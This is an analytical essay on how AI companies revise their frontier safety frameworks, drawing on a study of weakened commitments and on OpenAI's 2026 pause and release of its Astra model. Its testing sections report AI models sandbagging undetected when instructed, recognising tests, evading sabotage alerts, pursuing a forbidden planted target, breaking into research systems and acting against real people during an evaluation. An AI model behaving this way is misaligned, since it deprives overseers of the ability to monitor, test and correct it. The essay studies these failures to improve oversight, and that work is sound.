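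They raise a further objection with an example from the law. A worker spends a career in five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that protecting the worker would have made no difference, because the other four mines exposed the worker anyway. Some courts would still hold every owner liable. Each mine's marginal contribution is zero, yet together they caused the disease. AI companies could reason the same way, each correctly finding that its own safeguard was useless while the others had none. The calculation measures what a company can achieve alone, but it is a poor guide to who is responsible or what the companies should agree to do together.

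### Whether pausing alone raises total risk

The bolder part of Anthropic's argument is that a careful company can do harm by stopping. This is possible if users move to a more harmful model. Suppose company A withdraws its model, and company B's model causes five times as much harm per use. If more than a fifth of A's users switch to B, total harm rises. Withdrawal cannot raise total harm in this way if B's model is no more harmful than A's.

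However, Anthropic's old commitment was largely about pausing training, which a company can do while still serving its customers. Any harm would come later, as the company fell behind and lost influence over how others build AI. Anthropic has published no estimate of this effect and wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. A pause could also reduce risk elsewhere if it warned others and prompted them to act, as Williams and Freund suggest. Nobody has measured that effect either, so the claim that one company's pause raises total risk is a forecast.

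A record of companies using their competitor clauses would help, but no company seems to have formally invoked one. Anthropic had its clause for sixteen months and then rewrote the policy. OpenAI would have to publicly acknowledge any adjustment it made under its clause, but DeepMind would not, so DeepMind could have relied on its clause without outsiders knowing.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

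OpenAI has since slowed down without waiting for its rivals. On 7 August it announced that Astra might be Critical, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a slowdown that went beyond the two-week pause in training. On 18 August, the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, was still on hold. Much of the work on Astra was also on hold until it met new security standards. OpenAI wrote that meeting these standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It did not make any part of the slowdown conditional on its competitors' actions.

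Six months earlier, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor. OpenAI showed that this claim was too strong by keeping an expensive promise when it could have argued, as Anthropic had, that its rivals would carry on.

But the pause is limited evidence about the general argument. OpenAI's models had recently broken into its own research systems, so it had selfish reasons to improve its containment. Its announcement did not claim that any rival had a Critical model with weaker safeguards, which is the situation its marginal-risk clause was written for, so we don't know whether OpenAI would have slowed down if it had been behind. The pause was also short and partial. By 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* was describing how the company would resume frontier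 training with stronger defences. No one has shown whether total risk rose or fell in the meantime.

OpenAI does not appear to think it can do much more alone. In September, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said AI companies might need to slow development as research became more automated and monitoring less reliable (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*). The following month, OpenAI called for collective action by developers, combined with government intervention, to slow frontier AI development. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that the company would soon discover how hard it is to get every leading developer to agree.

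These positions are consistent if pausing alone harms a company more the longer the pause lasts. A company will probably keep its place after a two-week pause but may lose it after two years. Karnofsky was worried about a pause of years, and the collective-action argument is strongest for pauses that long. It is a much weaker reason to abandon a promise to stop for a few weeks while testing and securing a dangerous model.

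## Whether revisions mostly weaken commitments, and whether outsiders can tell

How much suspicion a loosening deserves depends partly on how companies usually revise their commitments. Outsiders could reasonably give a company the benefit of the doubt if companies mostly improved their commitments and explained the exceptions, but it would make sense to ask for evidence first if companies mostly weakened them without saying so. A few well-known cases can't settle which is true, since people remember retreats better than routine improvements, so Zhu tried to count every change.

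### How Zhu counted

Zhu collected 43 framework files from twelve companies, along with nine companion documents and whatever the companies had published about their revisions. Seven companies had revised their frameworks, which gave 19 pairs of consecutive versions. The main results come from twelve of these pairs.

For each pair, Zhu listed the commitments in the earlier version and looked for each one in the later version. Zhu recorded whether the company had retained, strengthened, weakened, or removed it, or moved it to a companion document or a list of recommendations. Commitments that appeared only in the later version counted as additions. This produced 710 entries. A change is material if it alters a commitment's scope, its threshold, who must act, how strongly the company is bound, what it will disclose, or what it must do about a test result. New wording with the same force is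 not a material change.

Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. If so, the change is classed as announced. It is partially announced if the account mentions the commitment, or a recognisable group that includes it, but not the direction or substance of the change. It is silent if the account mentions neither the commitment nor such a group. General remarks about "refined processes" don't count as a mention.

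For a revision with *M* material changes, of which *P* are partially announced and *S* are silent, Zhu calculates two rates:

strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

lenient rate = *S* / *M*

For example, the version that OpenAI revised in April 2025 contained 41 commitments. OpenAI kept nine of them, strengthened two, and weakened, removed or moved the other 30. It also added ten, for a total of 42 material changes. Its changelog fully identified 18 of the changes, including the clause about rivals' releases, and partly identified 14. It did not mention the other ten, such as the loss of continued access for outside researchers. The strict rate, which counts partly identified changes as undisclosed, is therefore 24/42, or 57%. Leaving those out gives a lenient rate of 10/42, or 24%.

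### Weakenings and additions

Across the twelve pairs, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them, or 75%, the company weakened, removed or moved the commitment.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
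| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, 10 to 20 February 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No account | No account |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | No account | No account |
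| xAI, August to December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 | No account | No account |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account | No account |

The share stays between 67% and 78% whichever company Zhu leaves out, so no single company is responsible for the result. Zhu's rule that a change in both directions counts as a weakening also makes little difference, since the share is 70% without those mixed changes.

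More seriously, the 75% leaves out the 173 commitments that companies added. Companies usually loosen a framework by editing or deleting a sentence, but they often tighten one by writing a new sentence, so the 75% reflects nearly all of the loosening and only part of the tightening. If additions count as tightening, 230 changes loosen commitments and about 250 tighten them, which puts loosening at 48% of the total.

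That figure depends heavily on Meta, which more than doubled the length of its list of commitments and supplied a third of all the additions. Without Meta, weakenings are again the majority, at 55%. An addition may also commit a company to very little, because Zhu counts even sentences that say only what a company "may" do.

The seven pairs outside the main count could also shift the balance. Five are Anthropic revisions that Zhu set aside because the company published a redline for each, which shows every edit, so no change could be silent. That makes sense for measuring silence, but those revisions still loosened or tightened something. Anthropic narrowed its protection against insiders in one and gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust more power over outside reviews in another. Zhu traced one of the five, from version 3.0 to 3.1, as a separate check and found that Anthropic kept 56 commitments,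 weakened four and added one. Including this pair would leave the share at 75%, but nobody has counted the other four revisions.

A more serious problem is that the method counts every commitment equally. Microsoft's decision to discuss improvements once a year instead of twice is one weakening, and so is Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to delete model weights as a last resort. A company could more than make up for abandoning a pause in the count by adding a dozen promises about record-keeping. The counts support the claim that companies usually weaken an existing commitment when they alter it, but they don't show whether the frameworks as a whole have become weaker, which depends on how much each commitment matters.

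### What the companies' accounts leave out

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account from the company. Zhu found that the companies had not announced 118 of the 392 material changes in these revisions, or 30%, and had announced another 134 only in part. The lenient reading counts only the unannounced changes as silent. The strict reading also counts the partly announced ones, which brings the total to 252, or 64%.

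Longer explanations were not much more complete. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 but fully identified only a third of its changes. Google DeepMind used 358 words and six bullet points for version 3.1 and identified just over half. Companies that listed more separate items tended to identify more of their changes, though with eight revisions this could easily be chance.

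These figures depend on how finely the reader divides the text. Someone who splits one commitment into three will count three silent changes where another reader counts one. When Zhu grouped the changes by section, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. No similar count exists for other kinds of regulated documents, so it is hard to know whether 64% is unusually high.

A redline solves most of the problem. Anthropic's redline for version 3.1 marks all five material changes, including two that its written summaries did not fully identify. But readers still have to find those five among editorial changes, such as a new version number and date, and for two of them, Anthropic never states in writing whether the commitment became stronger or weaker. Similarly, in its summary of version 3.3, Anthropic wrote that it had revised an important threshold, the one for novel chemical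 and biological weapons, "to better track the threat model of concern". Readers can tell from this where to look, but not whether a model now has to be more dangerous to reach the threshold.

By Zhu's count, companies partially announced 81 changes to existing commitments, and 69 of these weakened the commitment. This suggests that if a company says only that it has revised or clarified a commitment, a reader with no other information should guess that the company loosened it. The guess will sometimes be wrong, but the company can correct it by briefly stating the direction of the change.

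California began requiring large developers to publish a justification for material changes in January 2026, but the share of changes that companies didn't disclose did not fall. By the strict measure, it was 60% for the three revisions before that date and 67% for the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect, but they do show that a company can explain why it revised a framework without telling readers everything it changed.

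### Whether companies are quieter about weakenings

The result most damaging to the companies, and also the least secure, is that weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings and 62% of additions. If each change were independent, a gap this large between weakenings and strengthenings would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

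On the lenient reading, the gap almost disappears. Companies failed to mention 61 of 187 weakenings (33%) and 16 of 54 strengthenings (30%). But they were more likely to describe a weakening vaguely, and fully identified only 30% of weakenings, compared with 48% of strengthenings.

The result therefore depends on whether a change counts as fully or only partially announced, which is the question the coders disagreed on most. Zhu was the only human coder. Anthropic's Claude coded the changes first, and Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually. Claude models then repeated the coding, and Zhu re-examined every entry on which a repeat run disagreed. Two different Claude models then coded a sample of fifty. Their agreement with Zhu was measured on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Both scored 0.92 on whether a commitment had become stronger or weaker.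 They scored about 0.6 on how fully the company had announced the change, below the 0.667 that researchers commonly require for even tentative conclusions.

Re-examining the disputed entries cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, because Zhu reclassified many silent changes as partially announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, and the share of weakenings from 77% to 75%. So the finding that most changes weaken commitments looks solid, while the lenient rate is sensitive to small differences in how a coder reads the rules. Anthropic's models also judged Anthropic's own documents, which account for about a third of the changes. This could have led to favouritism, but Zhu has published every decision with the passages behind it, so anyone can check.

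Much of the gap comes from one company. Google DeepMind fully identified none of the 23 weakenings in its two revisions, but 11 of the 17 strengthenings. Without those two revisions, Zhu's counts give 65% for weakenings and 59% for strengthenings. Weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight revisions, but the pattern is less consistent than it sounds. In one of the seven, the difference was two percentage points and there were only four strengthenings. Even if weakenings and strengthenings were equally likely to be silent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time.

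DeepMind's record is real evidence about DeepMind. It is weaker evidence of a habit across the industry.

### Telling a correction from a retreat

Even with a complete list of changes, outsiders couldn't tell whether a company had learned something or given something up. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored the twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit research organisation. They rated each company from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best provision from any company on every criterion would have scored 54%.

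Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the study, so Stelling and colleagues scored them again. Both lost points on several criteria. xAI, for example, had replaced "would" with "may" in several places, and discretionary wording earns less credit under the scoring. But the researchers did not conclude that either company had become less safe. A company might have found that its original commitment was badly calibrated, or simplified its public document while improving its internal practice. Without changelogs and reasons, outsiders could not easily distinguish these possibilities from a real weakening of commitments.

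They cite version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy as an exception because the company explained at length why it had removed the pause. Zhu found that 58 of the 86 changes in the same revision were not fully identified, which is among the less flattering results. Both findings can be true, because readers could learn why Anthropic gave up its largest commitment and still not learn that it had stopped keeping a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. To judge a revision, readers need both the reasons for it and a list of the changes.

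Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies also state their risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm they will accept. Suppose a company says it will accept no more than a 1% chance per year of a cyberattack that causes $1 billion in damage. If it later raises the threshold for its safeguards but keeps that tolerance, it is claiming that the old threshold was stricter than necessary, and outsiders can ask for the evidence. If it raises the 1% to 3%, it is accepting more risk, and no test result could justify that by itself. Outsiders can rarely tell these changes apart at present, because every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance.

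The scores measure whether a framework describes a practice, not whether the practice is good, so a company could earn points for a precise threshold that is far too high. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI had helped write the third-ranked framework, which belongs to G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, relies on expert judgement, which, unlike Zhu's counts, gives more weight to the commitments that matter most. Seven reviewers graded nine companies using evidence gathered up to 3 June. The report says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause, and one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

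The grades are harder to interpret. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, gave Anthropic a C+ for its safety framework. By July Anthropic had a B−, even though it had dropped its pause in the meantime. Meta rose from D+ to C−, Google DeepMind fell from C+ to C, xAI fell from D+ to D, and OpenAI stayed at C+.

Four companies' grades changed, but only Meta's moved in the direction that Zhu's counts would suggest. Anthropic's revision contained far more weakenings than strengthenings and additions, yet its grade rose. DeepMind and xAI tightened more than they loosened between the two indexes, yet their grades fell. This may be because the reviewers chose their own weights and graded each framework against an absolute standard, and because the panel had gained a member. Neither the grades nor the counts directly measure whether a framework has improved.

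The reviewers' prior views also matter. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. The index also isn't independent of the other research. The institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, and Zhu used some of SaferAI's examples to calibrate the coding. Agreement among the three is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each had been done independently.

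OpenAI's conduct a month later, in August, also complicates the claim about pause pledges. The reviewers had criticised the company for making its requirements depend partly on competitors, but it held up training on Astra without invoking that clause. The reviewers may still be right about the weaker wording, though it did not predict what the company would do.

### Changes in practice that leave the text alone

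The Midas Project, a non-profit, runs a dashboard called Watchtower that logs edits to AI companies' safety policies as they happen, including unannounced ones, and records apparent violations. It catches things that comparing documents would miss.

Google DeepMind's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, who wrote about the case for The Midas Project, a Google spokesperson said that the older model's evaluations applied, and later added that the company had run further tests before the launch. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher took this as a sign that the updated Deep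 Think had been running on the new model all along.

If that is right, Google loosened a safeguard for a week without changing the text of its framework, so Zhu's method would not record it. But The Midas Project looks for broken and weakened commitments and doesn't report how many commitments companies kept, so its cases show that retreats happen and what they look like, but not how common they are.

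### What the pattern says about motive

Companies may weaken their commitments for profit and play it down, but Zhu also considers two explanations from the study of organisations. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, writing about the Challenger disaster, argued that specialisation can stop anyone in an organisation from seeing the whole of what it is doing. On this account, the people who write a changelog describe the changes they had in mind and miss the rest. That would make changelogs patchy, but would not bias them against reporting weakenings. Other researchers have argued that organisations present a reassuring formal structure to outsiders while doing something different in practice, which would produce such a bias.

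Zhu thinks the gap between 70% and 52% fits the second explanation better, but doesn't infer that anyone meant to deceive. Changelog writers may just be proud of what they have added. Under the lenient reading, companies leave out weakenings and strengthenings at nearly the same rate, as Vaughan's account would predict, which weakens even this modest conclusion. The vagueness may also come from the kinds of changes being described. A new review board has a name and is easy to announce, whereas a decision to make the rules less prescriptive can alter twenty commitments at once, and a writer may cover them all in one sentence.

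The reasons for the weakenings are just as hard to tell from the text. A company may be admitting that it would not have kept a commitment, which Williams and Freund consider better than leaving it in place. They also fear that other companies will copy Anthropic's weaker commitments, but the evidence for this is mixed so far. Of the four companies that revised their frameworks in the five months after version 3.0, Meta and Google DeepMind strengthened more existing commitments than they weakened, while xAI and Naver did the opposite.

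The timing of a revision can reveal more than its wording. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded those thresholds. The version of the framework published in August no longer contained them. A company might make this change to avoid its own rule, or because it had tested a model above the thresholds, found it less dangerous than expected and concluded that they were too low. xAI published no account of the revision, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. It could have helped them by saying when it first doubted the thresholds and what it knew about Grok 4 at the time.

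## Whether testing can show that a safeguard is no longer needed

xAI could have defended dropping its thresholds with evidence that Grok 4 scored above them and still gave attackers no serious help. Such evidence is hard to produce. To show that a model has a dangerous ability, testers need one convincing demonstration. To show that it lacks the ability, they have to deal with every other reason why they might not have found it.

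### Why finding nothing proves so little

Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. If the model can, the company's test will reveal this with probability *d*. If it can't, the test will still give a false alarm 2% of the time. After a test that finds nothing, the chance that the model has the ability is

0.3 × (1 − *d*) / (0.3 × (1 − *d*) + 0.7 × 0.98)

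| *d* | Chance that the model has the ability, if the test finds it | The same chance, if the test finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 2% |
| 70% | 94% | 12% |
| 40% | 90% | 21% |

When a test finds a danger, the evidence is almost as strong even if the test often misses dangers, but a clean result from such a test is much less reassuring. Anyone who wants to remove a safeguard because of a clean result therefore has to show that the test would be likely to detect the danger if it existed.

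A model's test score may be low simply because the testers stopped too soon. According to the AI Security Institute, a research body within the British government, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three out of ten attempts. At that rate, testers who tried only three times would have had about a one-in-three chance of seeing no success. They would still have learned something from the failed attempts, since the model completed 22 steps on average. A model may also stop halfway because it has used up its allotted computing, not because it lacks the ability to continue.

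A clean result can also go out of date. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that a later version of the same model doubled the earlier success rate and completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no earlier model had managed.

Refusals lower *d* in a different way, because a refusal looks like an inability to answer. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for the model, reports that Astra scored 48% on a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, and 63% after an adjustment for refusals. Testers try to avoid refusals by using a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained not to refuse. But even that version's score isn't a reliable upper limit on the model's ability. On a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, Astra's helpful-only version did slightly worse than the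 ordinary one, so OpenAI reported the higher score.

The model may also recognise the test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. In December, AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reported that OpenAI had acknowledged the same trend in its newer models. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs of test awareness in a large minority of Astra's samples when the model reasoned at length.

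A model can recognize that it is being tested and still do its best. However, OpenAI found that when it told Astra to underperform on purpose, the model could do so without its monitors detecting it, including monitors built to catch deliberate underperformance. There is no good evidence that Astra does this unprompted in tests of dangerous capabilities, but if a model did, its developer might not find out.

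Running more trials makes it less likely that testers miss a failure by chance, but does little about the other problems. If the testers have left out a tool that attackers would use, even 3,000 trials without a failure will all have that same flaw.

Evidence of danger can also be wrong. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI thinks the model may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it recalled. OpenAI then tried twenty more recent flaws, and the model found and used two previously unknown flaws. Outsiders can check this claim by examining the flaws, but they have nothing similar to examine when a company reports that its model could not find any.

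Testing can still rule out a dangerous capability in some cases. A model that fails every stage of a task, even with good tools and a large budget, is probably far from being able to do it. Ruling out the capability becomes difficult when the model does fairly well, which is usually when a company has put safeguards on it.

### Claude Opus 4: adding protection on doubt

A company can prepare a safeguard without first settling whether it is needed, as Anthropic did with ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4. Its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold for chemical and biological weapons to go without those protections, but it had improved on some of the relevant tasks. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted to be ready before it had to be and expected its first attempt to need correcting.

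Opus 4 then did clearly better than its predecessor on several tests, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic still didn't know whether the model had crossed the threshold, but it applied the protections because it couldn't rule this out. It did rule out the need for the even stricter ASL-4 standard, whose threshold was higher.

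Anthropic's policy required the higher standard unless the company had determined that a model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that several other companies acted similarly in 2025, releasing models with additional safeguards after tests failed to rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons.

Anthropic wrote that it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 "has not surpassed the relevant Capability Threshold". Read literally, this condition is easier to meet than the one for never applying them. A new model just under the threshold would need ASL-3 protections because it was not far enough below, but could lose them later because it had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic probably didn't intend this difference, and its policy would still have required a model to be well below the threshold.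 But a condition for removing protections should include the same margin as the rule it relaxes.

Anthropic does not appear to have used this option. A company can add a filter after a week of worrying results, but the study that would justify removing it may end after stronger models have arrived, as Anthropic's laboratory trial did.

### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to release

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some training for Astra for two weeks. It also halted research workloads that could run code or reach the internet, and examined each one before letting it resume.

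After only a few days of testing Astra, OpenAI decided on the evening before its 7 August announcement that it could not rule out Critical capability. It paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It also promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

By 18 August, OpenAI had written the principle about danger and safety into its daily operations. If its monitors raise a highest-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to investigate. OpenAI expects them to stop the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" that the alert is false.

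While its largest training run was on hold, OpenAI said it was doing smaller ones to study how the models behaved, check its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". It restarted the large run on 28 August and said on 1 September that the new safety and security requirements were in place.

These two statements describe different kinds of evidence. A company can put a requirement in place by installing a control, but evidence of alignment has to come from the model's behaviour. OpenAI published some behavioural evidence on 1 September. It had taken the hardest tasks from the cyber test involved in the Hugging Face breach and planted an easier but forbidden target in the surrounding infrastructure. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after that target in more than half of its runs when OpenAI switched off its usual safeguards, while Astra never went after it.

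This is a large improvement in a relevant situation, but the clean result has weaknesses. There were only two planted targets, and the model may have recognised the trap. In an easier and less dangerous set of tasks, Astra still looked for ways around a barrier in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. On 9 September, OpenAI amended its system card to emphasise that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. That is a fair reading of the evidence, and it applies just as much to the decision to restart training. OpenAI had not said in advance what result would be good enough to justify that decision.

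On 1 September the company also designated Astra as Critical. In expert tests against a well-protected browser and operating system, the model had found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. The definition requires such attacks on "many" hardened systems, or new kinds of attack carried out from start to finish. OpenAI could have argued that two systems were not many. It could also have cited an outside evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, in which the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for Sol, but none in the top category, "Elite". OpenAI chose the more cautious reading even though it was more expensive.

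Two days later, on 3 September, OpenAI released the model. It argued that new safeguards reduced the risk enough, not that Astra was less dangerous than it had feared, since it had just concluded the opposite. When tested with attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also added monitoring that could stop suspicious activity, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. It warned that these measures would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that this included tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

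| Restriction | When OpenAI lifted it | What it relied on | Who checked, as far as OpenAI has said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in training models for deployment | By 18 August | Stronger research systems, tests of their defences and wider monitoring | OpenAI |
| Pause on Astra work that fell short of the new controls | One workload at a time | Each workload meeting the controls | OpenAI |
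| Hold on the largest training run | 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place | OpenAI |
| Hold on general release | 3 September | Tests of refusals, behaviour and monitoring | OpenAI, with some outside tests |
| Limits on advanced cyber use | In stages, beginning with a few testers | Choosing who gets access | OpenAI |

As in model testing, testers who fail to break a filter may not have tried hard enough. A 91.5% refusal rate also offers less protection than it seems to against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. The true figure depends on how similar the attempts are, and Astra's other safeguards would stop some of those that got past the model. OpenAI had also chosen requests that were good at fooling its earlier models, so ordinary attackers should do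 worse.

Monitoring was the weaker part of the case. In the system card, OpenAI disclosed that Astra's written reasoning revealed less about its behaviour than Sol's had. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sabotage the company's services and conceal the sabotage, Astra sometimes avoided the most urgent kind of alert. A special monitor that could see everything Astra did caught nearly all of these attempts. OpenAI released Astra anyway because it was less inclined than Sol to break restrictions. This may have been the right decision, but OpenAI relied partly on tests of Astra's inclinations to make up for a decline in the company's ability to monitor it.

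Outsiders mainly measured what the model could do. Irregular tested its cyber abilities, and SecureBio, a non-profit, tested its biological ones. Outsiders also tested some of the protections. SecureBio examined the model's refusals, and the security company Gray Swan measured its resistance to malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files. But OpenAI itself judged that the safeguards were sufficient.

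### What the British institute found in December

Three months after the release, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on a harder simulated company network, which had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it in every completed run, but Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, and that its fastest took just over five hours and about $50 of computing.

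The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was defending the network. A mistake in the setup also gave the models a head start. The result is still good independent evidence for OpenAI's designation, because breaking into a hardened network from start to finish is close to the definition of Critical.

The exercise does not test the decision to release the model, because that decision depended on safeguards that the institute had turned off. To test it, someone would have to repeat the exercise with the safeguards on and with testers trying to get past them. If anything, the result makes this second test more important, since anyone who got past the safeguards would have a very capable tool.

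*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reported that the institute had expected the network to resist models for "a lot longer". Sol's failures were real, and someone could easily have concluded from them that models were a long way from this ability, but the next model succeeded every time. A company that removes a safeguard because of a clean test result should therefore say which model the result covers, and test that model's successor before removing the safeguard for it too.

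In August, the AI Security Institute paused its most dangerous cyber tests after AI agents took action against real people during one of them. It said that before resuming, it would tighten limits on internet access, add live monitoring, and review how it designed the tests. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it made these changes with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, then resumed most of the work on 1 October. Because the institute had published its conditions first, readers could compare them with what it did. But the conditions only listed changes to make, and would have been stronger if they had also required a result, such as how many simulated escapes the new monitoring had to catch.

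### A worked example: narrowing a biology filter

Suppose a company's filter on biology questions blocks 8% of legitimate requests from university biologists. (The numbers here are invented.) The company wants to stop blocking questions about routine laboratory problems, which should lower the figure to 1%.

Testing should begin by naming the danger that the filter exists to prevent. Anthropic, for example, says it worries about people with basic scientific training who need help over a long period with a process that often fails, so its filters don't try to block every commonly available fact. A company with this threat model can argue that answering a routine question adds little to the danger. But someone could ask fifty routine questions in a row as part of a weapons project, so the company also has to test long conversations as well as single answers.

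Next, before any trials, the company should decide how much worse the narrower filter may be. With the present filter, expert attackers get useful help with a dangerous task in 2% of attempts, and the company decides to accept an increase of less than one percentage point. This is a non-inferiority test, and as in a drug trial, the margin has to be based on how much harm people are willing to accept.

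The company then has attackers try both filters. For 95% confidence that the increase is below the margin, and an 80% chance of passing if the two filters are really equally good, the number of attempts with each filter is about

6.2 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

where *p* is the present success rate and *m* is the margin. With *p* at 0.02 and *m* at 0.01, this comes to about 2,400. Had the company chosen a margin of five points, about 100 attempts would have been enough, but it could then have approved a filter that let through more than three times as many attacks. A company that picks its margin after seeing the results can almost always find one that it passes.

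The attackers also need to know what has changed. Someone who repeats last year's attacks will mostly test the parts of the filter that the company hasn't changed. Most attempts should disguise a weapons question as a routine laboratory problem, since that is the dangerous new strategy. The company should give the attackers the tools a real attacker would have, or the result will have the same weakness as any other clean result.

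If the narrower filter passes, the company can introduce it in stages, perhaps to a few universities, then to 1% of all users, then to everyone. Meanwhile, it can keep the old filter running, not to block anything but to mark every conversation that the change has let through, and reviewers can read a sample of these. Suppose there are 10,000 such conversations a week. If reviewers read 600 at random and find nothing worrying, then by the rule of three the rate could still be as high as one in 200, or 50 worrying conversations a week. So the reviewers should also read the conversations that the old filter rated most dangerous, since those are the most likely to reveal a problem.

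The company should decide in advance what would make it bring the old filter back. The trigger might be two confirmed cases of serious help to an attacker, or one reliable method of getting weapons advice through the newly opened category. A more capable model should also be a trigger, because its routine advice may be more useful to an attacker. Whoever is on duty should be able to restore the filter without first persuading the product team.

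Biosecurity experts from outside the company should see the plan before the trials and the full results afterwards. They could publish their conclusion and keep the details of the attacks private. If they see only the results the company selects, their approval adds little evidence.

The company would need far less evidence to widen the filter. After one credible report of a dangerous answer, it could reasonably block the category that afternoon and measure how much this hinders biologists over the following month. A mistaken block would annoy people, but the company could undo it. It should still take that measurement, because otherwise the filter will grow with every report and never shrink.

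The full procedure would also be excessive for small corrections. If a filter blocks questions about yogurt, engineers should be able to fix it without first running 2,400 trials in which testers try to get help building a weapon. A sensible rule would let engineers correct obvious errors quickly, require a log that outsiders can inspect, and reserve the trials for changes that lift restrictions on a whole subject or for a large group of users.

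### Exemptions that companies have published

The closest published case is the set of customer exemptions in Anthropic's ASL-3 protections. From the start, Anthropic allowed some customers to use its models without certain filters. A customer must already have a relationship with Anthropic and show that it is legitimate, has basic security and has followed the usage policy. Anthropic then grants an exemption for particular purposes and continues to monitor the customer. It may switch the filters back on if it sees possible misuse or use outside those purposes.

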